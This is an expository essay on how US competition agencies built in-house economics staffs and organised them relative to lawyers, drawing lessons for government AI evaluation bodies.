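# How competition agencies built in-house economic expertise, and what AI safety institutes can learn from it

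## What competition agencies decide and what AI evaluation bodies test

A competition agency is a public body that enforces competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. It pursues cartels, stops dominant firms from shutting out their rivals, and blocks mergers that would leave customers with too little choice. The European Commission does this work for the European Union. The United States has two, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice. No other member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has two agencies with overlapping powers, according to the FTC's note for the *Roundtable on Changes in Institutional Design of Competition Authorities* (2014).

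Lawyers have led the American competition agencies for most of their history. This is normal in Washington. Pautler (2015) points out in *A Brief History of the FTC's Bureau of Economics* that many agencies there employ economists, but economists run only the Federal Reserve. Over about a century, though, competition agencies have built permanent economics staffs that help decide which cases to bring.

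Governments now face a similar staffing problem with artificial intelligence. AI evaluation bodies, commonly called "AI safety institutes", are government organisations that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Britain set up the first in 2023. Officials at these bodies need specialists as much as antitrust lawyers came to need economists, and competition agencies have long experience of what can go wrong when lawyers and specialists work together.

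### From first look to court

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the buyer and seller in a deal above a certain size must notify both the FTC and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, before they close. The agencies agree which of them will review the deal, and that agency's staff screen the filing. Most reviews end there. If the staff want to know more, they send each firm a "second request" for business documents and data. The firms must substantially comply and then typically wait another 30 days. The agency can then drop the matter, negotiate a settlement that restores competition, or go to court to stop the deal, according to the FTC's public guide to merger review.

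Within the FTC, several lawyers and at least one economist investigate a deal together. They interview people in the industry, work out how the deal might cause harm, and test that theory against the data. The lawyers and economists then write separate memoranda with their recommendations, and each group sends its memorandum through its own chain of managers to the commissioners, who vote. To open a case, the commissioners need only a "reason to believe" that a firm has broken the law and that acting would serve the public interest. Finding the firm liable requires a higher standard, a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a violation is more likely than not. At the Justice Department, an assistant attorney general appointed by the President decides whether to sue, and the department then has to persuade a federal judge. The European Commission can prohibit a merger itself, and the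 firms must go to court to overturn its decision.

Two recent changes have made the American agencies more alike. For 91 years, Supreme Court precedent kept presidents from dismissing FTC commissioners without cause. In June 2026 the Court overturned that precedent six to three and upheld President Trump's firing of commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The decision left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department's enforcers are, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. The FTC also used to try the merits of merger cases before its own administrative judge. It now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

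Investigating a suspected abuse takes longer. Nobody files a form, and no statutory deadline applies. Staff may start from a rival's complaint or a press report, and the commissioners must vote before anyone can compel a firm to hand over evidence. American law prohibits monopolisation, which the FTC summarises as a firm with market power winning or keeping a dominant position by excluding competitors. The nearest equivalent in European law is called abuse of dominance. In 2009, for instance, the FTC accused the chipmaker Intel of using threats and rewards to keep computer manufacturers from buying rival chips.

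In such cases the FTC can issue a complaint, which an administrative law judge inside the agency tries. The commissioners hear any appeal, and a firm that loses can go on to a federal appeals court. The FTC used this process against Realcomp, a Michigan service through which estate agents share listings, for refusing to pass discount brokers' listings on to public websites. The commissioners ruled against Realcomp in 2009, and an appeals court upheld their decision in 2011. After a complaint is issued, FTC rules bar the investigating staff, including economists, from discussing the case privately with the commissioners who may later judge it, so an economist with doubts has to raise them before the commissioners vote to issue it.

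### Why some rules need economists and others do not

How much economics a case needs depends heavily on the legal test. A per se rule bans a practice without requiring proof of its effects. Courts apply per se rules to price fixing, bid rigging and market division between competitors because they long ago concluded that such agreements are, in the FTC's phrase, "so inherently harmful to consumers that they are always illegal". The prosecutor has to prove that the agreement existed, which is lawyers' work. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs a practice's actual good and bad effects on competition before deciding whether it is illegal.

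A lawsuit against Leegin, which made belts and other leather goods under the Brighton brand, shows the difference. In 1997 Leegin announced that it would not supply shops that discounted below its suggested prices. Kay's Kloset, a women's clothing shop in Lewisville, Texas, at one time earned 40 to 50 percent of its profits from Brighton. In 2002 Leegin discovered that the shop was selling the whole line at 20 percent off, asked it to stop, and cut off supplies when it refused. The shop's owner sued. Since 1911 American law had banned agreements on minimum resale prices per se, meaning regardless of any benefits, so the trial court would not let Leegin's economic expert testify about the policy's possible benefits. The jury awarded $1.2 million, which the court tripled, and with legal fees Leegin owed almost $4 million.

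The appeal ended in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007). By five votes to four, the justices overturned the 1911 precedent and put minimum resale prices under the rule of reason. They argued that the same contract can help or harm competition. Suppose one shop pays for a showroom and trained staff, but a customer who learns about the product there buys it from a discounter. The first shop loses the sale and soon cuts back on service. A minimum price removes the discounter's advantage, so shops compete on service instead, and the brand may compete better against other brands. But if a group of shops has secretly agreed to keep prices up and pressed the manufacturer to enforce the agreement, customers pay more and get nothing in return. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, cites evidence that American druggists once had the power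 to make manufacturers do this.

The contract alone is not enough to tell these two stories apart, but the Court named some facts that help: how many competing manufacturers use the practice, whether the manufacturer or the retailers started it, and how much market power the manufacturer has. Establishing these facts takes market data and someone trained to interpret it. So when a court moves a practice from the per se rule to the rule of reason, it creates work for economists on both sides of the case. Merger review does too, because officials have to predict prices and quality in a market that does not exist yet.

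### Two kinds of mistake and two schools of thought

An agency or a court can err by blocking harmless conduct or by allowing harmful conduct. If Leegin's policy funded better service, the old rule punished something that helped customers. If a cartel of shops was behind a similar policy, a court that accepted the service explanation would leave customers overpaying. A stricter rule blocks more harmless conduct but allows less harmful conduct. Better evidence can reduce both mistakes, but it takes time and money, and a case-by-case test also leaves firms less certain about what they may do. Most arguments about antitrust policy are about which mistake is more common and which does more damage, and two schools of economics gave different answers.

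Structuralist economics, dominant from the 1950s to the early 1970s, is the view that concentrated markets, where a few firms make most of the sales, usually perform badly. The reasoning goes that each firm can see what the others charge, so they can keep prices high without meeting to fix them. If newcomers also find it hard to enter, because a factory or a famous brand costs too much to build, nothing forces prices back down. The structure of a market therefore shapes how firms behave, which in turn shapes the results for customers. An enforcer who accepts this can learn a good deal from market shares alone and will worry about letting concentration grow. Pautler (2015) records in *A History of the FTC's Bureau of Economics* that the FTC began a programme in the late 1960s and early 1970s that relied heavily on industry structure, with breakfast cereals and cars among its targets.

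The Chicago school holds that many large firms and restrictive contracts are efficient, and that enforcement should require proof of harm to consumers, typically higher prices or lower output. In its view, high profits attract new competitors, so a market will often correct the mistake of allowing a harmful practice, but it can't correct a court ruling that bans an efficient practice for every firm in the country. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning to defend minimum resale prices, and its opinion cites Robert Bork and Richard Posner, two of the school's best-known writers. Whether the agencies came to depend too much on the school is still disputed.

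### Helping to build a case and judging it

Economists at a competition agency usually do two jobs. In the support role, they help lawyers build a case the lawyers want to bring. They collect data, critique the studies that the firms' consultants submit, and prepare for trial. In the evaluator role, they independently advise the decision-makers on whether to bring the case. Pautler, who worked in the FTC's Bureau of Economics from 1978 to 2014, calls this wearing "two hats".

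One head might struggle with both. An economist who has worked for months beside a team of lawyers may conclude that their case is weak. Saying so means telling the commissioners that colleagues have misjudged it, and the economist will probably need those colleagues on the next case. The lawyers can anticipate this. According to Pautler, they sometimes withhold information from economists, mainly because economists do not always push for enforcement when the lawyers want it. Outside consultants seldom have this problem, because their clients want support and nobody expects them to weigh the public interest.

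Economists are also outnumbered, which makes dissent harder still. In *Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright*, Wright (2015), then an FTC commissioner who had worked in both bureaus, describes a typical case in which one or two economists sign their memorandum while six to a dozen lawyers sign theirs, generally with their managers' endorsement. He saw a symptom of the strain when economists found that harm was possible but unlikely, yet recommended a settlement instead of closing the case. That recommendation is inconsistent with the FTC's own legal standard, which requires reason to believe that harm is likely even for a settlement.

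The FTC gave a more positive account in its note to the OECD. It reported that disagreements were relatively infrequent, because lawyers and economists know that the commissioners will read both memoranda and so take each other's arguments seriously. That may be right, but disagreements would also be infrequent if staff thought dissent wasn't worth the trouble. Wright was drawing on personal experience to argue for a stronger economics bureau, and thought that most recommendations escaped the pressure. Still, Wright and Pautler agree on where the strain lies, and neither blames anyone for it.

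### The position of an AI evaluation body

An AI evaluation body might test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, whether it can break into a computer network unaided, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. Its testers also try to get round the developer's safeguards. The developer starts out knowing far more than the testers because it trained the model and has run its own tests. It can also usually pay specialists more than a government can. When it reports that a model is safe to release, officials have to judge a technical claim made by a better-resourced firm.

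Antitrust officials face a similar situation, because merging firms hold the sales data, hire economists to analyse it, and present the results to the agency. AI tests can also err in two ways, as merger reviews can, by missing a dangerous ability or by flagging one that would do no harm in practice. But a competition agency can compel evidence and ask a court to stop a deal, whereas the powers of AI evaluation bodies vary, and some need developers' consent even to get access to a model.

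For both economists and AI testers, the most important questions are who hires and manages them, whom they can tell when they disagree, and how anyone checks their methods.

An agency can place its experts in a separate economics office under a chief economist, or embed them in legal or programme units whose heads manage them. *Agency Economists* (2019), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, also describes a hybrid, in which embedded economists do the analysis and a central office reviews it. Embedding brings faster decisions, but the analysis is likely to be worse and less of it may reach the agency's leaders, according to *The Economics of Organizing Economists* (2008), a blog post summarising work by the economists Luke Froeb, Paul Pautler and Lars-Hendrik Röller. The FTC has a separate office, the Bureau of Economics. In 2006 the bureau had 70 economists with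 doctorates, in an agency of about 1,000 people, half of them lawyers, according to Salinger and Pautler's *The Bureau of Economics at the US Federal Trade Commission*. The bureau hired and promoted its own staff, subject to review by the FTC's chairman, who also appointed the bureau's director and could dismiss them at will.

A separate office allows economists to take their dissent to the commissioners, because their own memorandum does not pass through the lawyers' managers. Wright's account suggests that dissenting is still difficult in practice, even with this formal channel.

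One check on an agency's methods comes in court, where the other side's economists attack them. Agency economists can also check their methods by measuring what happened to prices after mergers that went through. Salinger and Pautler, who both worked at the bureau, mention two such studies of oil mergers, one in Louisville and one in Michigan, and neither found any harm. These studies can show that an agency was wrong to allow a merger, but they are much less help in showing that it was wrong to block one, because there are no post-merger prices to measure.

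## Economists under lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission, 1914 to 1961

The FTC kept its economists in their own unit for its first 40 years, put more than half of them under lawyers in 1955, and reversed the change in 1961. The main source for these years is Pautler, who was an FTC economist and manager for 35 years and plainly thinks economists should have their own office. He warns that few records survive of economists' work on cases before the 1960s. For the 1950s he relies partly on two outside reviews, by the Bureau of the Budget (the president's budget office) in 1960 and by the law professor Carl Auerbach in 1964.

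### Writing reports

The FTC grew out of the Bureau of Corporations, which Congress created in 1903 to investigate big companies and publish the results. Its supporters hoped that publicity would make firms behave better, but the staff first had to get the facts. At a 2003 discussion of the history of the FTC's economics bureau, Michael Lynch, one of its former heads, described the Bureau of Corporations' first two investigations (FTC 2003). The big meat packers opened their books only after the government assured them that it would not use the contents to prosecute them. To study Standard Oil, the staff used railroads' records instead, but one railroad, the New York Central, refused to let them in.

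President Woodrow Wilson at first wanted the FTC to be a body of experts that gathered facts and made recommendations. Congress also gave it power to enforce the law and to compel firms to hand over information. When the FTC opened in 1915, its Economic Division took over the report writing. The division had a bigger payroll than the agency's lawyers until about 1922, but by 1939 the lawyers' payroll was three times as large as the division's.

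According to Pautler, the division's reports mostly described an industry in great detail, using interviews, subpoenaed documents and accounts. They tested no hypotheses and were not economics in the modern sense. The largest, on gas and electricity companies, ran to 95 volumes. By 1933 it had cost about $22 million in 2013 prices. It contributed to several major laws, including the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935.

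For a time economists also had a formal say in the FTC's legal cases, through a review panel that at one point had three economists and three lawyers. By 1925 the FTC had shrunk the panel and removed the economists. Some of the division's staff still helped lawyers with litigation, including 17 in 1924.

### The price of unwelcome reports

In 1918 the FTC published a study of the five largest meat packers, which it suspected of collusion, and recommended that the government take over the stockyards and refrigerated rail cars. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce attacked the study. A *New York Times* editorial writer complained of the FTC's "bolshevist and propagandist tendencies", and a senator called its Chicago office "a nesting place for socialists". The Chicago staff cleared their names but lost their jobs. In 1921 Congress put the Department of Agriculture in charge of supervising the packers.

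In 1926 Congress attached a condition, called a rider, to a spending bill. It barred the FTC from paying for economic studies unless someone alleged a violation of law or both houses requested the study. The FTC's chairman, William Humphrey, approved because he wanted the agency to cooperate with business. The congressman who oversaw the FTC's funding accused Francis Walker, who ran the Economic Division, of spreading "wild-eyed theories and idealism". Congress dropped the rider after 1928. Pautler doubts that it had much effect, since it would have been easy to allege a violation.

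A House committee voted to halve the FTC's budget, but the cut never took effect. Congress then passed a rider in 1933 that permanently barred either house from ordering an FTC study without the other. Between 1914 and 1939, Congress, the President and other agencies requested 80 percent of the FTC's published economic investigations. From the end of the Second World War to 1964, they requested only four, while the FTC started 29 itself. Starting its own studies left the agency more exposed to criticism. As Lynch pointed out at the FTC roundtable, when Congress has asked for a study, the agency can tell its critics that it was only following instructions.

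The rider may not have been the only cause. Lynch suggested that Congress had found other economists to ask. The growth of Congress's own staff from the 1940s fits the timing of the decline, which began around 1940, and a congressman could control the scope of a study more easily if his own staff wrote it. The Congressional Budget Office, which Lynch gave as an example, dates from 1974, much too late to explain the decline. Willard Mueller, who ran the economics bureau in the 1960s, blamed business interests that wanted to silence the FTC, and the riders are some evidence for his view.

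FTC economists got into their worst trouble over a 900-page report on the international petroleum cartel, which they finished in October 1951. It set out agreements among oil producers going back to the 1920s. The Middle East was in turmoil, and the White House withheld the report at the State Department's request. A Senate committee released a 378-page version in August 1952. The next year President Eisenhower, the first Republican in the White House for 20 years, appointed Edward Howrey as FTC chairman. About 40 of the agency's staff soon lost their jobs, including 16 economists, three of whom had worked on the oil report. Roy Prewitt, probably its main author, stayed at the FTC but was demoted several grades.

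People close to these events disagreed about the reason for the dismissals. Prewitt and one of the FTC's commissioners blamed the report. Steve Nelson, who joined the bureau in 1967 and talked to colleagues from the earlier period, did not. The new administration was cutting staff across the government, and John Blair, whom some credit with writing the report, was not demoted. Some recollections are also unreliable. Mack Folsom, another former head of the bureau, remembered finding a letter in an FTC safe in which President Truman ordered Howrey not to publish, but Truman had left office before Howrey became chairman.

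Economists made up 40 percent of those dismissed, although their bureau's share of the FTC's budget peaked at about 12 percent in the 1950s. They may have been singled out in reprisal for the oil report, but Howrey may just have thought the bureau had too many of the wrong people.

### The reorganisation of 1955

Howrey did say he wanted more economics in the FTC's cases. He recruited Jesse Markham, a Princeton economist, to lead the bureau. A 1950 law had strengthened the FTC's powers against mergers, but firms did not yet have to report mergers in advance, so economists looked for them in the financial press. Markham described the procedure at the roundtable. An economist who spotted a suspicious merger drafted a memorandum, Markham almost always approved it, and it went to the lawyers in the Bureau of Investigation. Previously, the economist's part had ended there. Markham began sending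 the economist too, to work on the case as an equal partner. The economist still answered to Markham and could ask him to step in if the lawyers seemed not to understand the point of the work.

Economists had little power even then. Markham recalled the head of litigation warning that "one incriminating letter in the files is worth the testimony of ten economists". In a 1964 article, he played down their influence in the 1950s. At times the bureau had only five or six economists with doctorates, nearly all the commissioners were lawyers, and the courts preferred simple rules.

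The economists also disagreed among themselves. Blair and Corwin Edwards, Markham's predecessor, relied heavily on market shares, in line with structuralist economics, while Markham wanted a broader rule-of-reason approach. The FTC tried the broader approach in its case against a merger by the flour company Pillsbury, after a judge found its original evidence too narrow. The case lasted into the early 1960s and ended without a decision. Pautler suspects that the lawyers felt economists had helped lead them into it.

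In February 1954 a consulting firm, Robert Heller & Associates, recommended moving economists into the legal bureaus. The FTC did so in 1955, placing 14 merger economists in the Bureau of Investigation, under the lawyers who ran its merger division, and two more in the Bureau of Litigation. About a dozen stayed in the economics bureau to write reports and take on overflow cases. The FTC also moved the accountants to the Bureau of Investigation and, in 1958, the financial statisticians to the comptroller's office.

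The stated purpose was better coordination, but Mueller said at the roundtable that Blair and Edwards had strongly opposed the lawyers' approach to the economics of cases, and that "the lawyers wanted greater control over the economists". Mueller did not work at the FTC in the 1950s, so his account is second-hand, but it fits Howrey's speeches. According to Pautler, Howrey made clear in them that he wanted economists to work under lawyers' direction.

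After the move, the economists in the legal bureaus worked almost entirely on mergers, because many of the lawyers in charge of other antitrust work saw little value in economics. Pautler presumes that these economists had little or no independent voice. The economists who had not moved had trouble doing research. In 1955 trials and trial preparation took up more than 60 percent of their bureau's resources, and a study of antibiotics that they had begun in 1953 did not appear until 1958.

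The bureau could still protect what it published. Some FTC lawyers preparing a case against the antibiotics makers pressed the bureau's director, Simon Whitney, to rewrite the study to help their case. He refused. Prewitt then wrote a short conclusion that satisfied the lawyers without changing the body of the study. An economist who reported to those lawyers would have found it much harder to refuse.

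In 1960 reviewers from the Bureau of the Budget described the FTC's economics bureau as "almost totally divorced from operations". They added that economists there and in the legal bureaus seemed resigned to being outsiders. The same year the FTC's chairman, Earl Kintner, told a Senate committee that lawyers and economists always had difficulty agreeing on terminology, and that "in our agency the lawyers usually win out".

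Paul Rand Dixon, President Kennedy's choice as chairman, promised to reunite the economists, and in mid-1961 he did so and put Mueller in charge. Mueller went on to win them a larger role in choosing cases. He recalled that the most competent economists were very glad to return. The legal bureau kept the accountants until 2002.

Pautler overstates how strongly these six years show that economists need an office of their own. Economists had little influence on cases before 1955, and the bureau had recently lost 16 economists. The people who put economists under lawyers may also have thought little of economics, which would explain both the move and the neglect that followed. The recovery had several causes too, since a new chairman, a new director and better-trained recruits arrived at around the same time as the separate office. Even with that office, economists were almost entirely excluded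 from non-merger antitrust cases for the rest of the 1960s.

The episode shows that lawyers won't necessarily listen to economists just because they work in the same unit. But with only one agency and no comparison group, nobody can know how the economists would have fared between 1955 and 1961 if they had stayed together.

### What each arrangement gains and loses

The economists Luke Froeb, Paul Pautler and Lars-Hendrik Röller set out a more general theory in 2009. None of them was a neutral observer, since Froeb and Pautler had helped run the FTC's bureau and Röller had been the European Commission's first chief competition economist. The blog post *The Economics of Organizing Economists* explains that they were applying the old question of whether companies should group their staff by skill or by line of business.

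Froeb, Pautler and Röller favor a separate economics office mainly because it would give the commissioners more information. Suppose the lawyers investigating a merger have found damaging emails, while the economists on the case expect new competitors to keep prices down. If the economists are embedded in the lawyers' unit, the head of the unit settles the disagreement and sends up one recommendation, perhaps to sue. The commissioners can't tell this case from one in which everyone agreed. Froeb, Pautler and Röller say that a single recommendation is not a "sufficient statistic", the statistical term for a summary that preserves all the relevant information in the data. Separate memoranda would at least show the commissioners that the lawyers and economists disagreed.

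*Reorganization of Economists at the FCC* (Ellig, Leighton and McHenry, 2025) makes a similar argument about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones. It cites a model of the State Department by the political scientist Thomas Hammond. If the department groups its political and economic officers by region, a regional supervisor settles their disputes, and the economic advice may never reach the head of the department. If it groups them by speciality, the head hears both sides of any serious dispute.

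Skill is another reason to keep economists together. A manager who is an economist can judge the quality of an analysis and move people to the cases that need them. Pautler expects economists who work for lawyers to lose their skills. Froeb, Kobayashi and Yun (2023) argue in *Organizational Form and Enforcement Innovation* that agency economists are well placed to develop new methods of analysis because they have conflicting roles, supporting lawyers and judging their cases. If they are right, this conflict has benefits as well as drawbacks.

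A separate office also gives economists some independence. Civil servants depend on their superiors' assessments for pay and promotion, so an economist takes a risk by criticising a manager's case. Ellig and colleagues quote one government economist who said that cost-benefit analysis is very difficult "if your boss wrote what you are analyzing". In a separate office, the lawyer who wants to bring a case doesn't assess the economist's work, although some pressure remains because the office's director also has a boss.

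Embedding economists among the lawyers also has advantages besides speed. An economist who works with the lawyers every day knows which questions matter legally, while one in another office may do excellent work on a question that is irrelevant in court. Working in a separate office can also make economists easier to ignore, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Improving Economic Analysis by Reorganizing Agencies' Economists*.

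Froeb, Pautler and Röller therefore favoured mixed arrangements. One was a separate office of economists with strong working links to the lawyers. Another was embedded economists with strong links up the chain of command and managers trained in both law and economics. In his later history, Pautler describes the article as implicitly favouring the first arrangement, which is narrower than the blog's summary.

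The political scientist Marc Eisner took the opposite view in a 1991 book, arguing, by Pautler's account, that economists would have more influence if they were not in a separate organisation. Pautler finds this mysterious, given how little influence they had between 1955 and 1961. He concedes that embedding economists might help for a while wherever lawyers wanted technical advice, but thinks the agency would eventually lose its independent assessments.

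That is a good argument against the view that embedding always helps. It is less convincing against the view that economists can do well under lawyers who value them, since few of the FTC's legal managers in the 1950s valued them. The debate has continued ever since. In 2008 two former FTC lawyers advising Barack Obama's transition team proposed cutting the number of economists, moving the rest into the legal bureaus and spending the savings on outside consultants. Most people in this debate have worked on one side of the divide between lawyers and economists.

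### Evidence from other agencies

Jerry Ellig, a former chief economist of the FCC, looked for evidence across the federal government in *Agency Economists*, his 2019 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States. He drew on organisation theory, earlier research and interviews with senior economists and lawyers at agencies that write regulations. He found much the same trade-off as Froeb, Pautler and Röller. He concluded that separate offices and hybrids may produce more thorough and objective analysis, but that embedded economists were more likely to have their work considered in decisions.

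Ellig also found that agencies could reduce the drawbacks of either arrangement. An agency with a separate office could put economists on the team that drafts a rule from the start, let them make their own recommendations to senior officials, and require the chief economist's approval. An agency with embedded economists could have senior economists manage them and a central office check their work. He thought full reorganisation was justified only where an agency consistently failed to produce useful analysis.

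These findings rest heavily on what senior officials told Ellig, and people who run an office may overrate it. Writing a general regulation also differs from deciding whether to sue a particular firm. Ellig took a firmer line in *The Organization of Economists in Regulatory Agencies*, where he and Konieczny concluded that putting economists in a single unit can make their analysis better and more independent. But the Administrative Conference's official recommendation did not endorse one structure over another.

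The FCC has tried both arrangements as well. Pautler heard from colleagues that its economists, who worked for lawyers, had very little say in the early 1990s. Then a new chairman appointed an economist as his adviser and in effect let that adviser veto projects. This gave the economists lower down influence, because the lawyers' projects now had to get past another economist. By 2004 they had lost that influence. The account rests on a couple of conversations, but it partly supports Eisner's side. It suggests that embedded economists can matter a great deal when the person in charge wants them to, but that their influence may not outlast that person.

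In 2017 another FCC chairman, Ajit Pai, set out to make a more lasting change. Most of the agency's roughly 60 economists were still scattered among its bureaus, and most reported to non-economists. The larger bureaus had chief economists, but the other economists did not report to them. Pai complained that the agency made little use of cost-benefit analysis and often sidelined its economists. A working group of four economists and three lawyers held 80 interviews inside and outside the agency. In December 2018 the FCC opened an Office of Economics and Analytics, where economists managed nearly all the other economists.

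The FCC also gave the new office specific powers. The office had to prepare a cost-benefit analysis for any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and to review every rule before release. In its first year it reviewed everything that came before the commissioners for a vote, even fines for failing to light a radio tower. Reviewing everything was inefficient, but few people outside the office could have said in advance which items raised economic questions, and some staff were surprised to learn that theirs did. The reviews also got the other bureaus into the habit of consulting economists. The office later agreed to speed up reviews of items that plainly raised no economic issues. A cover memorandum to the commissioners stated whether an item involved significant economic issues and whether the office was satisfied with how the draft handled them.

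The FCC gave the new office the same layers of management as the other bureaus, so that people at each level had counterparts to talk to and the office did not become isolated. Economists who had specialised in an industry mostly continued to work on it. The working group had wanted the chief economists to stay in their bureaus and act as go-betweens. The FCC moved them into the new office instead, partly because it needed experienced managers and partly to avoid friction between two sets of economists.

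One FCC economist said in 2019 that the job used to be supporting the chairman's policy decisions, and added, "Now I'm much freer to speak my own mind." That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that economists changed any decisions. The main account of the reform also comes from people with a stake in it, since Ellig had been the FCC's chief economist and Leighton works in the new office. They argue that moving economists into one office would have achieved little without the new powers and working habits that came with it. This seems plausible, but the FCC made all these changes at about the same time, so its experience can't show how much the separate office contributed on its own.

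## Economists in the US Justice Department and the rewriting of merger rules

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division changed more slowly than the FCC, which moved most of its economists in a single reorganisation. Between 1965 and 1973, the Division's leaders turned a section that helped lawyers prepare cases into an office that also advised on which cases made economic sense. The fullest account of how this began is *The Merger Guidelines of the U.S. Department of Justice*, by the economist Oliver Williamson, who worked at the Division in 1966 and 1967. He wrote it because he and a former colleague thought Donald Turner, their boss at the Division, deserved more credit.

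### Turner's small steps

In the early 1960s, American officials and judges sometimes treated efficiency as a reason to block a merger. The FTC held in 1962 that a merger could be illegal if it gave the buyer a "decisive advantage in efficiency" over smaller rivals. When the FTC challenged Procter & Gamble's purchase of the bleach maker Clorox, the buyer's lawyers insisted that nobody could prove the deal would save money. In a 1966 dissent, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the only consistency he could find in merger cases was that "the Government always wins".

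In 1965, Turner became the first head of the Division with a doctorate in economics. He also had a law degree and taught antitrust at Harvard Law School. His 1959 book with the economist Carl Kaysen was one of the main texts of structuralist economics, and it treated limiting market power as the chief purpose of antitrust. But according to Williamson, Turner worried that others were taking good arguments too far.

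Turner moved slowly because he needed the Division's career lawyers, who found the new cases, ran the old ones and would still be there after he left. Strict enforcement also had supporters in Congress and on the Supreme Court. So Turner rarely dropped a weak case already under way, and instead had the lawyers replace its bad arguments with better ones. But he refused to approve new cases that rested on poor economics, even when the Division could have won them.

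At his weekly meetings with section heads, Turner began asking about the economic merits of each case. He filled the Evaluation Section with recent law graduates who accepted that economics should influence the choice of cases. Many of them had been students of his or of his deputy, Edwin Zimmerman. He also created the post of Special Economic Assistant, held first by William Comanor and then by Williamson, who each reported directly to Turner. Williamson received about 40 matters in a year, 30 of them cases. The Division's existing Economics Section continued to support litigation.

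One of those matters was a proposed merger between the two daily newspapers in a small community. It would clearly have increased the owner's power over prices, but it might also have cut costs, and Williamson was surprised to find that nobody had worked out how to weigh the two. A simplified example shows his method. Suppose the papers sell 100 copies a day at $1, which just covers their costs, and the merged paper charges $1.10. Ten readers stop buying. Each valued the paper at between $1 and $1.10, so together they lose about 50 cents. If the merger also cuts costs by one cent a copy, the owner saves 90 cents on the remaining 90 copies. Society gains about 40 cents a day overall, even though the price rose ten times as much as the cost fell.

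The 90 remaining readers now pay $9 a day more. The calculation ignores this because the money moves from readers to the owner and isn't lost. Economics can't settle whether an enforcer should ignore it too. Williamson published the analysis in 1968. Savings did not become a defence for merging firms, but he believes the analysis helped to end the hostility towards them.

### The Economic Policy Office

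The head of the Economics Section retired in 1973. Thomas Kauper, who by then ran the Division, and his Special Economic Assistant, George Hay, used the opportunity to abolish Hay's post and turn the section into the Economic Policy Office, with Hay as its director. On the organisation chart, the new office ranked equally with the Office of Operations, which supervised the Division's lawyers. The Economic Policy Office hired four economists with doctorates in its first year.

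Williamson may be too generous in presenting this as the natural completion of Turner's work, because economics was spreading through Washington anyway. In *The Evolution of Clayton Section 7 Enforcement* (1986), Bruce Owen, a former director of the Economic Policy Office, traced a 25-year rise in the government's use of economic analysis back to Robert McNamara's Pentagon. The Division would probably have hired more economists without Turner, though perhaps later and with more resistance from its lawyers.

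The office's successor is now called the Expert Analysis Group. In 2018, when it was still the Economic Analysis Group, the Department of Justice said it had about 50 economists with doctorates. Career managers and a deputy assistant attorney general, usually a professor on leave, led the group. A March 2026 recruitment notice, *Expert Analysis Group (EAG) Positions at the DOJ Antitrust Division*, gives the number of economists as "nearly 50". According to the Department's *Expert Analysis Group* page, statisticians, data scientists and financial analysts work alongside them. These are round numbers from recruiting material and may not reflect recent departures. *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations*, by the law firm Steptoe, cites an estimate that the Antitrust Division has lost at least 86 lawyers and economists since the second Trump administration began.

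### From Schwinn to Sylvania

Soon after Williamson arrived in September 1966, Turner asked him to look at the government's case against the bicycle maker Schwinn. Schwinn gave its distributors exclusive territories and kept its bicycles from reaching shops outside its approved network. Richard Posner, then a young government lawyer, was drafting the Supreme Court brief. He and Turner wanted to show the justices that economists at the time thought such restrictions usually limited competition.

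Williamson thought the economists were wrong. He had trained at Carnegie, where economists studied how organisations work from the inside. He argued that a distribution system can break down if each dealer looks after only its own interests, and that restrictions on dealers might hold the system together and help customers. He recalls that his objection got "precisely nowhere". In 1967 the Supreme Court made such restrictions illegal per se wherever the manufacturer had already sold the goods to the dealer.

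Williamson remembers the government's brief as asking for a per se rule. But ten years after its Schwinn decision, the Supreme Court said the government had abandoned its per se theories on appeal and argued only that Schwinn's restrictions were unreasonable. If that account is right, the Schwinn decision went further than Turner had asked.

Williamson had direct access to the head of the agency, who had a doctorate in economics himself and was confident that the economics he knew was enough. Lawyers ignoring an economist was therefore not why Williamson lost, and a better reporting line would not have helped him.

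The Supreme Court reconsidered the rule in 1977, in a dispute between two private companies. Sylvania, a television maker whose share of national sales had once fallen to 1 or 2 percent, had cut the number of its dealers and let each sell only from approved locations. Continental, a San Francisco dealer, fell out with Sylvania over Continental's plan to sell in Sacramento. Turner and Posner, who had both changed their minds by then, took part in amicus briefs (advice to the court from outsiders) against the per se rule. The Court overruled *Schwinn* and put restrictions like Sylvania's under the rule of reason, using the argument about competition between brands that it would repeat in *Leegin*.

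Economists inside the agency had little direct effect on this reversal. Williamson had made the kind of argument that later won in 1966, but it changed nothing at the time. Academics had more influence. They criticised *Schwinn* throughout the ten years between the two cases, and Posner and Turner were both professors when they returned to the question.

New justices mattered at least as much. Five justices signed the *Sylvania* opinion. Four of them had joined the Court since 1967, and the fifth, Potter Stewart, had dissented from the per se rule in *Schwinn*, so none of them had to give up a rule he had once supported. Still, courts don't often overturn a precedent after only ten years, and the new justices might have left this one alone if scholars hadn't given them a well-developed case against it.

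### The merger guidelines of 1968 and 1982

Merger guidelines are an agency's published statement of how it decides which mergers to challenge. Turner circulated a draft of the Division's first set in the spring of 1967. Many career staff disliked it. They saw uncertainty about the rules as an advantage because it deterred mergers. They also worried that published limits would become a floor, preventing the Division from winning cases against smaller and smaller mergers.

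Turner finally issued the Department of Justice's *1968 Merger Guidelines* on his last day in office. They were stricter than the ones he and Kaysen had sketched in 1959. According to Williamson, Turner took most of the limits from recent court decisions because looser ones would have implied that the government and the courts had been wrong, and he didn't want a fight with his staff or Congress.

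Turner believed in much of the guidelines' strictness and did not accept it only as a compromise. The guidelines rest on the structuralist economics he had helped to develop. Niefer argues in *Donald F. Turner at the Antitrust Division* that Turner's policy used the best economics of its time and looks outdated only because economics later changed.

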